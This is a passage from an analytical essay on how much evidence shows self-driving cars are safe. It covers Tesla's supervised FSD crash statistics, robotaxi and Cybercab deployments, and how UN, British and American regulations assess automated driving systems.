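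Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates also consider the published data incomplete. The complaint is fair for incidents that don't end in a crash. The violations in Austin became public because the school district had recorded them, and few other road users keep such records.

Waymo has some reasons to withhold its targets. The targets change as its methods improve, and a number can be misleading without the scenarios behind it. Favaro and colleagues also wrote the criteria in general terms so that companies with different technology could use them. But Waymo could still give a regulator the targets and predictions for a release in advance, confidentially if necessary, and compare them with the results afterwards. Planned American performance tests could provide another outside check if they include situations like a stopped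 school bus, where a car can break the law many times before anyone is hurt.

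## Tesla's claim that miles driven will show readiness

Tesla's software has driven far more miles than Waymo's, but a person supervised nearly all of them. By early 2026, customers had driven more than 8.4 billion miles in their own cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to Teslarati, a Tesla news site. Tesla displays the running total on its website, and its leaders have cited the crash record from those miles while promising that the cars will soon drive themselves.

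### One network in place of written code

In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of FSD. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that this version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ rules with a single end-to-end network that works from camera images. Versions 13 and 14 added sound as an input and let the network take several seconds of driving into account.

*Article 39* presents Tesla's evidence for exemptions from a United Nations regulation that would let it offer FSD in Europe. The network learns to imitate good human driving, and Tesla calls safe following distances and obedience to traffic signals "natural emergent properties" of that learning. Nobody programmed the following distance, so regulators have no b_max to set. Mobileye made this complaint about end-to-end systems. Tesla considers the network incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations."

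One of the exemptions would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. Tesla checked 708 European samples in which the car had done this, and in 98% of the high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median vehicle around it. Many drivers would do the same, but a program that compared the car's speed with the limit would have flagged all 708.

Some conventional checks remain. Tesla counts how often automatic emergency braking intervenes while FSD is driving, so the braking system still runs alongside the network. It intervenes 74% to 84% less often with FSD than when people drive. Another system monitors the driver, gives escalating warnings and stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. Unlike RSS, neither system compares each planned manoeuvre with a formula.

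### What a large fleet can teach

Tesla's strongest argument is that a large enough fleet will encounter even the rare situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller recounts how Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, explained the company's training method at a Tesla event in April 2019. Engineers find a situation that the software handles badly, collect similar examples from customers' cars, retrain the network on them and send the updated network to the fleet.

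Tesla had over a billion miles of data at the time, and Waymo had about 10 million. If a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once in 10 million miles, Waymo would have had about one example and Tesla about 100. Tesla's cars also collect data while people drive them, and engineers can replay those recordings to see what a new release would have done. When a supervising driver takes over, the intervention marks a likely mistake without anyone labelling the images.

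Karpathy has called making such software reliable a "march of nines". Each added nine, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the last. A car that handles 99% of its trips can give an impressive demonstration, but if it needs to handle 99.9999%, four of the six nines remain, or about two-thirds of the work.

A big fleet helps because with each added nine of reliability, it takes ten times as many miles to find the same number of failures. Suppose engineers want 1,000 failures to learn from. They need 10 million miles of driving if the system fails once per 10,000 miles, and a billion if it fails once per million. Between January and October 2025, Tesla's newer cars in North America drove about 6.3 million miles a day with FSD, enough to cover 10 million miles in two days and a billion in about five months. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300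 miles a day, would need 91 years to drive a billion miles. But Mobileye's executives expect each tenfold improvement to be harder than the one before, and more data won't help with hazards the cameras can't detect in glare or darkness.

The network can learn nearly as much from a supervised mile as from a driverless one, but a supervised mile is much weaker evidence of how safely the car drives by itself.

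### Tests and forecasts since 2019

Tesla's leaders have described readiness in several ways. The table draws on Miller and on a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished.

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, the chief executive: over a million cars with "feature complete" self-driving by mid-2020 | Still unfulfilled in late 2025 |
| July 2025 | Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief: a car on FSD is "10x safer" | Tesla changed its method in November and now claims seven times |
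| July 2025 | Musk: robotaxis for half the US population by the end of the year | About 50 robotaxis in Austin in spring 2026, and small services in Dallas and Houston |
| November 2025 | Musk: 85% fewer crashes, and permission to text while driving in "the next month or two" | No permission six months later |
| January 2026 | Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, doubling every month | The Bay Area cars had human drivers |

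Musk made permission to text depend on a close look at the safety statistics, but he didn't say what figure would be good enough. *Article 39* similarly calls 700 million miles on ordinary roads in 2025 "sufficient exposure for non-highway safety validation" without using an acceptable level of risk to calculate how many miles are needed.

Miles between interventions is another common measure. Tesla displayed it on two large screens in a Utah office, and a former employee told Reuters that it went "up and down like the stock market". The measure combines interventions of different seriousness, because a driver may take over to prevent a crash or only because the car chose the wrong lane.

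Long runs without an intervention are also weaker evidence than they seem. Teslarati mentions David Moss, who became known for driving over 10,000 miles on version 14 without taking over. By RAND's formula, 10,000 such miles show with 95% confidence only that the car needs a driver to prevent a crash no more than once in about 3,300 miles. The example is also selected for its length, since drivers whose runs ended early attracted no attention.

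### Why supervised crash rates say little about the car alone

A supervised car crashes only when the software gets into trouble and the driver fails to prevent the crash. If the car alone would crash r times per mile, and the driver fails to prevent a share m of those crashes, then

recorded crash rate = r × m

Suppose the car would crash once every 10,000 miles without a driver's intervention, and the driver fails to prevent 1 in 100 of those crashes. The company would then record one crash per million miles, a hundredth of the rate without the driver.

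Tesla can measure the product of r and m, but not either one separately. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion supervised miles, or one per 5.3 million miles. Cars with very different values of r and m could have that same collision rate.

| Share of crashes the driver fails to prevent | Miles between major collisions without the driver |
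|---|---|
| All | 5.3 million |
| 1 in 10 | 530,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 53,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,300 |

The true share is probably not tiny, because it includes collisions that nobody in the car could have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Tesla has not published the figure.

RAND calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and Tesla's total had nearly reached that distance by early 2026. But those miles measure how safely Tesla's customers drive with FSD. They would have been very strong evidence of readiness if they had all been driverless and on one release.

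In its European filing, Tesla says that FSD's crash rate depends partly on the driver's ability to take over, and argues that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterize it. That is a fair argument for approving a supervised system, but it also means Tesla can't use the same crash rate as evidence for a car with no driver.

Tesla's best reply is that FSD's record is improving. The rate of major collisions with FSD on urban collectors, the busier streets within towns, fell 43% from 2024 to 2025, and Tesla reports that drivers were also disengaging the system less often. Unless the drivers had become better at catching mistakes, the software must have improved. This is good evidence of progress, though it doesn't show how much more the software needs to improve.

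Supervision can also hide progress. Suppose engineers cut the crashes a car would have without a driver's intervention from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000. The driver now sees fewer mistakes, pays less attention, and fails to prevent 1 in 10 of these crashes instead of 1 in 100. The recorded rate stays at one per million miles even though the car has improved tenfold. Tesla argues that its drivers stay attentive, since only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after an inattention warning. If so, the drivers are probably preventing many crashes, and the gap between the recorded rate and the rate without supervision is larger than if they were inattentive.

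### From seven times safer to about twice

In November 2025 Tesla published a comparison in which cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the American average. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called it "marketing puffery" and thought nobody could conclude anything useful from it. The crash definition, the age of the cars and the choice of roads all favour Tesla.

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. For the American average, it uses federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla argues that this is the closest match among the federal databases, because another one consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property. But many towed cars have airbags that didn't deploy, and the database Tesla chose also records which airbags did. Marco Benedetti of UMTRI, a former NHTSA statistician,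 redid the earlier comparison for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, and the factor fell from ten to about three. If the same correction applies to Tesla's current claim, the factor would fall from seven to a little over two.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to the figures Reuters used. In Tesla's own data for 2025, people driving Teslas with modern safety features had 57% fewer major collisions per mile than people driving early models without them. The owners may differ too, but equipment probably explains much of that gap.

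*Article 39* offers a better comparison, between Teslas with FSD engaged and manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. It also separates the results by type of road.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
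| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, FSD's major collision rate is 61% lower than the rate for manual driving. Part of that difference arises because drivers use FSD more on highways, where collision rates are lower for both. At the manual rate for each type of road, the miles driven on FSD would have produced about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

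Federal data aren't split by road type in the same way as Tesla's, so Tesla estimated the American average's highway and non-highway rates from the pattern in its own cars. It similarly estimated the average rate of minor collisions from the rate of major ones. Any error in the major rate carries over to the minor rate, so the two "seven times" claims are not independent evidence.

Even the 49% is uncertain. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to engage FSD, and if they switch it off in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, those miles count as manual driving.

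FSD's reported crash rate also depends on the time limit for assigning crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before it, which it says allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was active. If a driver takes control because the car has steered into danger, and the impact comes six seconds later, Tesla counts a manual crash, which lowers FSD's rate and raises the rate it is compared with. But the longer window also includes crashes that drivers caused themselves after taking control. In a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators also raised the concern that Tesla's data may omit crashes severe enough to destroy the car's communications.

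Koopman's criticism is right about the sevenfold claim. The comparison within Tesla's fleet supports the more modest claim that an owner who uses FSD and keeps watching probably has fewer serious crashes than one who drives the same car unaided. It doesn't show that the car could do without the owner. If the 49% figure is accurate, the car alone would match a human driver only if its supervisors prevent no more than about half of the crashes it would otherwise have.

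### What former employees told Reuters

Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who marked up video from customers' cars for training, and a former self-driving engineer. The labellers described FSD failing to stop for school buses, make way for emergency vehicles and brake on motorway exits. In one case they described, a car that failed to brake on an exit hit a concrete wall. Two recalled near misses with children. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them.

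Reuters did not see the videos. The labellers' accounts show that FSD still failed at basic tasks, but not how often, since labellers see many clips because something went wrong. Two labellers who worked on the robotaxi launch said that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others, as one would expect from retraining a single network.

The employees' account of the robotaxi launch is more damaging to Tesla's argument. In January 2025 Musk called the software a "generalized AI solution" that didn't need detailed local maps. The employees say Tesla then spent months filming the streets of a small zone in Austin, and labellers marked up the video to teach the cars particular manoeuvres there. The Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. Local preparation is sensible, and Waymo does it openly. But if Tesla's cars depend on it, miles driven in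 Austin are weak evidence of readiness in Phoenix, and billions of miles elsewhere don't remove the need to prepare each new city.

### Robotaxis in Texas and Florida

The Austin service began in June 2025 with Model Y cars. One monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to take control, and others watched remotely. In January 2026, Tesla began offering the public rides without a monitor on board, but they were rare. Moss tried 38 times over about four days without getting one.

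Tesla has since expanded to Dallas, Houston and Florida, and some cars still had human backup drivers in September, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) describes practical problems with the service. In Dallas, a passenger from Reuters asked three times for a downtown address inside the advertised area, and each time the robotaxi left him about 15 minutes' walk away. In August, a robotaxi drove through a row of bollards, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*.

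By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes, or one per 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with Tesla's own figure for the average American driver, one minor collision per 229,000 miles. By that comparison, the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla, as the national statistic was to Cruise. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, while companies must report even light scrapes involving robotaxis. IIHS judged that people would have reported only 22% of the crashes in its study to the police. If the same share held in Austin, people would have reported about three of the 14 crashes, or one per 267,000 miles. Three crashes are too few to show whether the cars are better or worse than people, and monitors may have prevented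 others.

Researchers settled such questions for Waymo by reading its crash descriptions. They can't do this for Tesla, because the company routinely redacts its descriptions as confidential business information. Markey and his fellow senator wrote that no other company reporting to NHTSA does this.

Tesla has said that the Austin service has had no fatal accidents. That is weak evidence of readiness, since average human drivers would have a 95% chance of driving five million miles without a death.

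### A car without a steering wheel

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Texas had registered 45 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Nobody inside can take over, so only a remote operator could supervise the car.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had told the agency that the Cybercab met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the process and data behind that certification, including how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

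Tesla could have applied for an exemption, but exemptions are capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, and its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had said the cap would not apply to the Cybercab. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had also certified a vehicle without controls. It withdrew the claim after an NHTSA investigation and received an exemption about a year later. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought the Cybercab did not comply under any reasonable reading of the standards. NHTSA is meanwhile revising some of those standards. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that a proposal open for comment until 26 November would drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in such vehicles.

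Tesla could win or lose the argument over pedals and mirrors regardless of how well the Cybercab drives. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters that no public information suggested Tesla was close to safely deploying a car without controls over a wide range of conditions.

Driverless miles could begin to supply that information fairly quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an estimated 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles. By RAND's method, a fleet would have to drive about 1.9 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. If each car drove 150 miles a day, 45 Cybercabs would need about nine months and 1,000 would need less than two weeks. The larger fleet would need five years to drive the 275 million miles required for the same test on deaths. For outsiders to check the result, Tesla would have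 to publish the cars' mileage, which NHTSA does not require, and stop redacting its crash reports.

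## Safety cases in UN rules and objective tests in American law

Waymo's own Safety Board approves Waymo's releases, and Tesla certified the Cybercab itself. Governments have to decide how far to trust such judgements. A UN regulation from 2020 gives makers of lane-keeping systems a formula for one dangerous manoeuvre. The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving in general require a safety case. American law requires standards objective enough for a maker to test its own cars against them, and the federal regulator has only begun to work on a standard for driving behaviour.

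### A formula for cars that cut in

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Amendments raised the regulation's original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The regulation allows the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. This removes many of the situations that make driving hard to specify, but not all of them, since a slower vehicle can still move into the lane just ahead.

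In that situation, the car must avoid a collision if

TTC > v / 12 + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and TTC, the time to collision in seconds, is the gap divided by v. TTC is measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 cm past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

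The formula follows the simple braking rule. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a closing speed v over a distance of v²/12, and a delay of 0.35 seconds adds 0.35·v. Dividing the sum by v gives the right-hand side of the formula. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

| Gap at the lane marking | Time to collision | Must the car avoid a crash? | Result with that delay and braking |
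|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 1.3 s | yes | 1.2 m to spare |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | no | collision at about 17 km/h |

The regulation also describes a reference human driver, used to separate crashes that a competent and careful person could prevent from those that nobody could. The driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle has drifted 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake, after which braking builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². Like the driver in Waymo's NIEON model, this driver is always watching the road.

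At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the reference driver needs about 21 metres from the first sign of the cut-in. A car at the formula's limit, with the minimum 0.72 seconds of warning, has 19 metres. If both distances are measured from the same moment, the formula requires slightly more of the machine than the reference driver can do. It requires much less than Mobileye's safe-distance formula, which allows for the car ahead braking hard.

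This is a performance threshold that an engineer can check on a test track by measuring distance and time. It applies to the whole car, including perception, and works equally well for hand-written code and for a single network. Somebody had to choose the 6 m/s² and the 0.35 seconds, but after that a maker and a regulator could agree on whether a car had passed.

The formula does not cover a child behind a parked van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A committee could write more formulas, but it could not write one for every situation, which is why engineers began training networks.

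### One set of requirements under two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that wrote Regulation 157, voted on its general rules for automated driving in June 2026. It produced two documents with the same technical requirements because its members belong to two treaties. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains how the treaties differ. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which one country's authority approves a vehicle type and other members recognize the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members write the requirements into their own laws and may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

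Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving governments six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

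The American vote did not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a global regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so sends the forum its reasons in writing. China's representative said her country was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

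Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the statement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise points out that the draft has no single "bright-line" performance metric.

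### A careful driver without numbers

The central requirement of the new rules is that an automated driving system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver," and it must also be free from unreasonable safety risks. Unlike Regulation 157, the new rules do not specify a response time or braking rate for the competent driver.

Guidance proposed in July 2026 and summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a general concept. Makers should explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences. They may compare their system with a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, or combine approaches. If they use data on real drivers, they have to select and process it appropriately. The guidance does not treat any approach as inherently better than the others.

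Suppose a system avoids a crash in 58 of 100 dangerous simulated situations. Drivers drawn from the whole population would avoid 50, and a model of a driver who never looks away would avoid 62. Excluding drunk and distracted drivers from the population would raise the 50, perhaps past 58. Under the guidance, the maker argues for its choice of reference and the authority decides whether to accept it. Two authorities could decide differently, which matters for Regulation 185 because an approval in one country counts in the others.

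Groups with different interests have objected to this vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, told NHTSA that the standard defines neither the baseline nor how to show equivalence, and that codifying it too early could create ambiguity. Consumer Reports (2026) called a comparison with a hypothetical driver "insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". Both are right that a standard without a measure settles few disputes. But choosing a number too early could write the wrong comparison into law, such as a comparison with an average that includes drunk drivers.

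Other requirements sound absolute. In the January draft, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that no driving system can meet the collision requirement, because other people behave unpredictably and sensors can be blocked. It wanted regulators to base both provisions on unreasonable risk instead. That would make them achievable, but it would replace a fairly clear demand with one that is harder to measure, the same fault the group had just criticized in the driver standard.

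The Alliance's objection is stronger for traffic rules, because American states and cities write their own and many call for judgement. But some rules are quite definite. For example, a car must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Waymo had to recall cars that drove on.

The draft also has a definite rule that the car must remain stationary after a crash unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise. Cruise's software did the opposite when it pulled over with a woman underneath the car. The Alliance pointed out that help may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States. The rule could therefore leave a car blocking a fast road for some time.

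An expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed defining road users to include animals. Other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question.

### Auditing the company and checking its argument

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, which covers how the company works, and a safety case for each automated driving feature. According to UN News (2026), auditors check the management system, which must cover the product's whole life.

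The school-bus problem shows how an audit of the management system differs from a safety case. Auditors would check who in the company receives a complaint from a school district, how quickly engineers look at it, and who can take the cars off the road. The safety case would contain a claim that the car stays stopped while the bus's red lights flash, and an argument connecting that claim to evidence, such as simulations with the bus at many angles, track tests with a real bus, and records from the fleet. A regulator has reason to examine both, because a well-run company can still build a car that fails at this task, and a careless company can produce a good safety case.

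The maker must support the safety case with tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It must also show that its simulations are credible, for example by repeating some simulated cases on a track. If the simulated car stops 3 metres short of a dummy and the real car stops 1 metre short, the simulator overstates the safety margin, and its other results need correcting.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft covers even the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools, and that it never defines when validation is "sufficient". The second complaint is fair. On the first, the UN drafters have a good reason to be strict, because some of SMIRK's researchers found that two simulators can disagree.

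Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, but only on a sample. Suppose a maker submits 100,000 simulated results, of which 1% are wrong. An authority that repeats 50 of them, chosen at random, has a 39% chance of finding at least one error. Repeating 300 would raise the chance to 95%. Most of the assurance therefore comes from reading the argument and questioning the people who made it.

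Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". That danger is greatest in a country that requires safety cases but not independent review. Reviewers also need to know what to check, and in late September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper showing that the new regulation doesn't always make this clear. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes it along with the other papers for a meeting in Sydney in early October. Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 contain the requirements, and section 8 describes how authorities should assess them. The United Kingdom found requirements without a specific assessment, assessments with no matching requirement, and cases where the two had no direct link.

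Engineers who follow ISO 26262 would treat such gaps as a basic error. In a regulation, the gaps could let one authority check something that another does not. But they are easier to fix than the missing numbers in the driver standard. The paper asks whether the forum should align section 8 with the other two, simplify it or remove it.

### Reports from cars in service

Authorities approve a car based on an argument, so they need to find out whether the argument proves correct. The draft requires prompt notice of the most serious events, a short-term report on those and other significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Cars must also store data that investigators can use after a crash.

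The thresholds for reporting crashes are contested. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation gave the example of someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. A tow can also trigger a report, although a modern car may need one after a light bump breaks a sensor. The Alliance preferred to keep NHTSA's existing thresholds. Consumer Reports asked for more information, including whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether a remote operator was helping, and how many miles the system had driven. The mileage matters most because nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without it, as IIHS discovered with Waymo's competitors.

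Crashes are also too rare to give early warning of a bad software release. The European Commission presented research in Sydney on measures that might give such warning, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers tested these measures on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An analyst using following distance to tell a randomly chosen crash from a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving would be right about 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

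That signal is useful for monitoring a fleet, but it is a poor alarm for a single car. Suppose a warning level flags 80% of trips that end in a crash and 20% of normal trips, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. Out of 10,000 trips, the system would flag about 2,000, at most one of which would end in a crash. A sudden rise in flagged trips after an update would still be worth investigating.

An automated car normally calculates its distance to a pedestrian from its own perception. If the detector misses her, the log contains no dangerously short distance. Measuring safety by these distances therefore works for the planner's mistakes but not for the detector's, unless the maker also runs an independent check on the recordings.

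### Software updates and end-to-end networks

A safety case describes one software release, which the maker will soon want to replace. Consumer Reports praised the draft for expecting companies to keep their safety claims valid as the software changes. The UN's existing rules on software updates, in Regulation 156, also apply. It is less settled how large a change should send a company back to the authority. The forum's work list for the next phase, which runs to 2029, includes system updates and their thresholds, the adaptation of software parameters, and end-to-end AI.

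In October, the Netherlands proposed an approach based on auditing. A company would set up an AI management system alongside its systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. This system would cover how the company collects data, develops and validates its networks, controls changes and monitors results. The proposal would avoid special tests for AI products and repeat approvals for each new version of a network.

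The practical case for this is strong. A maker that releases software every six weeks cannot wait several months for each approval, and a slow procedure would delay repairs too. But retraining can also introduce new mistakes. An auditor can confirm that the company reran its tests after each change, but the Dutch proposal would leave it largely to the company to check whether those tests covered the situations that a particular release handles worse.

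In its paper for the Sydney meeting, Japan credits end-to-end systems with flexible responses to traffic and with lower costs, since they depend less on detailed maps. It is also concerned that people have limited insight into how such a network reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the forum first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments.

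Cruise's software had separate steps for locating an impact and choosing a response, so Exponent could explain why the taxi dragged a woman. If a single network did both, an investigator might establish only that certain images led to a certain path. The maker could retrain the network on similar images and show that the car now stops, but it would have trouble showing which other situations shared the fault.

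A requirement specific to end-to-end systems would also fit awkwardly with the drafting group's new mandate, which requires technology-neutral proposals. The forum could instead require any maker to explain a serious failure, by whatever method it chooses, well enough to identify similar situations. Makers of modular systems would usually find this easier. The group starts its new phase in The Hague in December and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

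The European Commission had already combined the two approaches in its regulation on fully automated vehicles. It kept performance requirements and tests but also required manufacturers to provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, because it considered these systems too complex to assess by tests alone.

### Britain's Act and Wayve's London service

The United Kingdom helped draft the UN rules and then passed its own law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also restricts misleading terms in marketing, so a maker could not sell a supervised system to British drivers as one that drives itself.

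Parliament told ministers to write a statement of safety principles and did not set a crash rate. The principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Act therefore combines a high standard for the individual car with something close to a positive risk balance. A car could meet the second condition by replacing bad drivers and still fall short of the first.

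The government collected evidence on these principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. It also planned a permit scheme from spring 2026 for small driverless taxi and bus services. If the principles only repeat the phrase about careful drivers, the officials who grant authorisations will have to decide what it means, as under the UN rules.

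Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving networks, already runs a taxi service in the city ahead of that decision. The service is supervised, so its crash record, like that of Tesla's customers, will not show how safely the network drives alone.

Wayve also sells its technology to car makers, which raises the question of who should hold the approval. The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency presented initial thoughts on this in October. If an authority could approve a driving system as a separate unit, several makers could install it without repeating the whole assessment. But the supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and responsibility might be unclear if the system and the vehicle work badly together. A network tuned to one arrangement of cameras may also perceive its surroundings less accurately from a taller vehicle, so the UK and its agency still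 want the system validated in the vehicle itself.

### Why American standards have to be objective

No American authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that it meets every federal safety standard, and NHTSA can test it afterwards, investigate defects and require a recall. One requirement of the brake standard, for example, is that a passenger car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. A maker can run that test, add a margin for worn tyres or an unlucky run, and sign the certificate.

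American law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms. In a 1972 case brought by Chrysler, a federal appeals court held that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, and that the outcome must depend on instrument readings rather than opinions. This protects makers from officials who change the pass mark after the fact, and it protects the public because a maker can't use argument to overturn a failing measurement.

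The "competent and careful" standard does not meet that requirement as it stands. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks most of the safety case doesn't either. The group argued that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum for how the vehicle performs, and that outside review doesn't remove the subjectivity. It still supported the UN vote, hoping for easier access to foreign markets.

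In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have given the agency independent assessments of their safety cases and management systems in return for a clearer route to permission for unusual vehicles. The agency has since withdrawn the proposal. It is now considering a chapter on safety cases in voluntary guidance, on which it is taking comments until July 2027.

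The agency does exercise judgement when it grants exemptions from the ordinary standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new procedure for automated vehicles, in which an exemption comes with an operational authorization. The authorization may begin with a small, slow service in one area and expand as the system improves, and the agency can change the terms later without starting over. Bishop and colleagues recommended a similar staged release under a regulator's control. But the procedure applies only to companies that need an exemption. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards however badly its software drives. Tesla avoided the procedure by certifying that the Cybercab meets those standards, so NHTSA's audit of that certification matters.

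As a result, the federal government checks an automated car's brakes before any crash but has no standard for whether the car will use them. NHTSA acknowledged in the Federal Register (2026) that many existing standards contain test methods and hardware requirements suited to the technology of the 1970s and 1980s.

NHTSA has begun work on performance requirements to fill this gap. The planned rule, ADS Performance Assessment (RIN 2127-AM99), is meant to let makers know "with certainty" whether their systems comply. The idea has public support. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" showing that automated vehicles can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver.

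### Passing the test and failing on the road

A fixed test can pass a system that is unsafe in situations the test doesn't cover. Many of the recalled Waymo cars would have passed a test that only required them to stop behind a school bus with its red lights flashing. They did stop, but then drove on too early. To detect that fault, the test would have had to continue until the bus switched off its lights, and whoever wrote it would have had to think of that beforehand.

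People get driving licences after a road test of less than an hour. This works tolerably well because we know which human abilities tend to go together. An examiner who sees a learner give way to one pedestrian can assume the learner would also recognize a pedestrian in a raincoat. Nobody can assume this of a neural network; SMIRK, for example, did much worse with a construction worker than with a woman in business clothes.

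Makers can also fit a system to the test. Volkswagen did this deliberately by programming its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers can fit a trained network to a test without any intent to cheat. If they know that the test uses a certain dummy on a certain kind of track, they will practise with that dummy and add the recordings to the training data, which improves the car's score more than its ability to recognize people.

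Varying the test helps, and NHTSA already writes some standards as ranges. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, for example, requires a car to succeed at any speed within a range. The agency could publish a range of speeds, angles, lighting and clothing, and choose the cases on the day of the test. If it drew 30 cases at random, a car that fails in 10% of the range would pass all of them only 4% of the time, but one that fails in 1% would pass 74% of the time.

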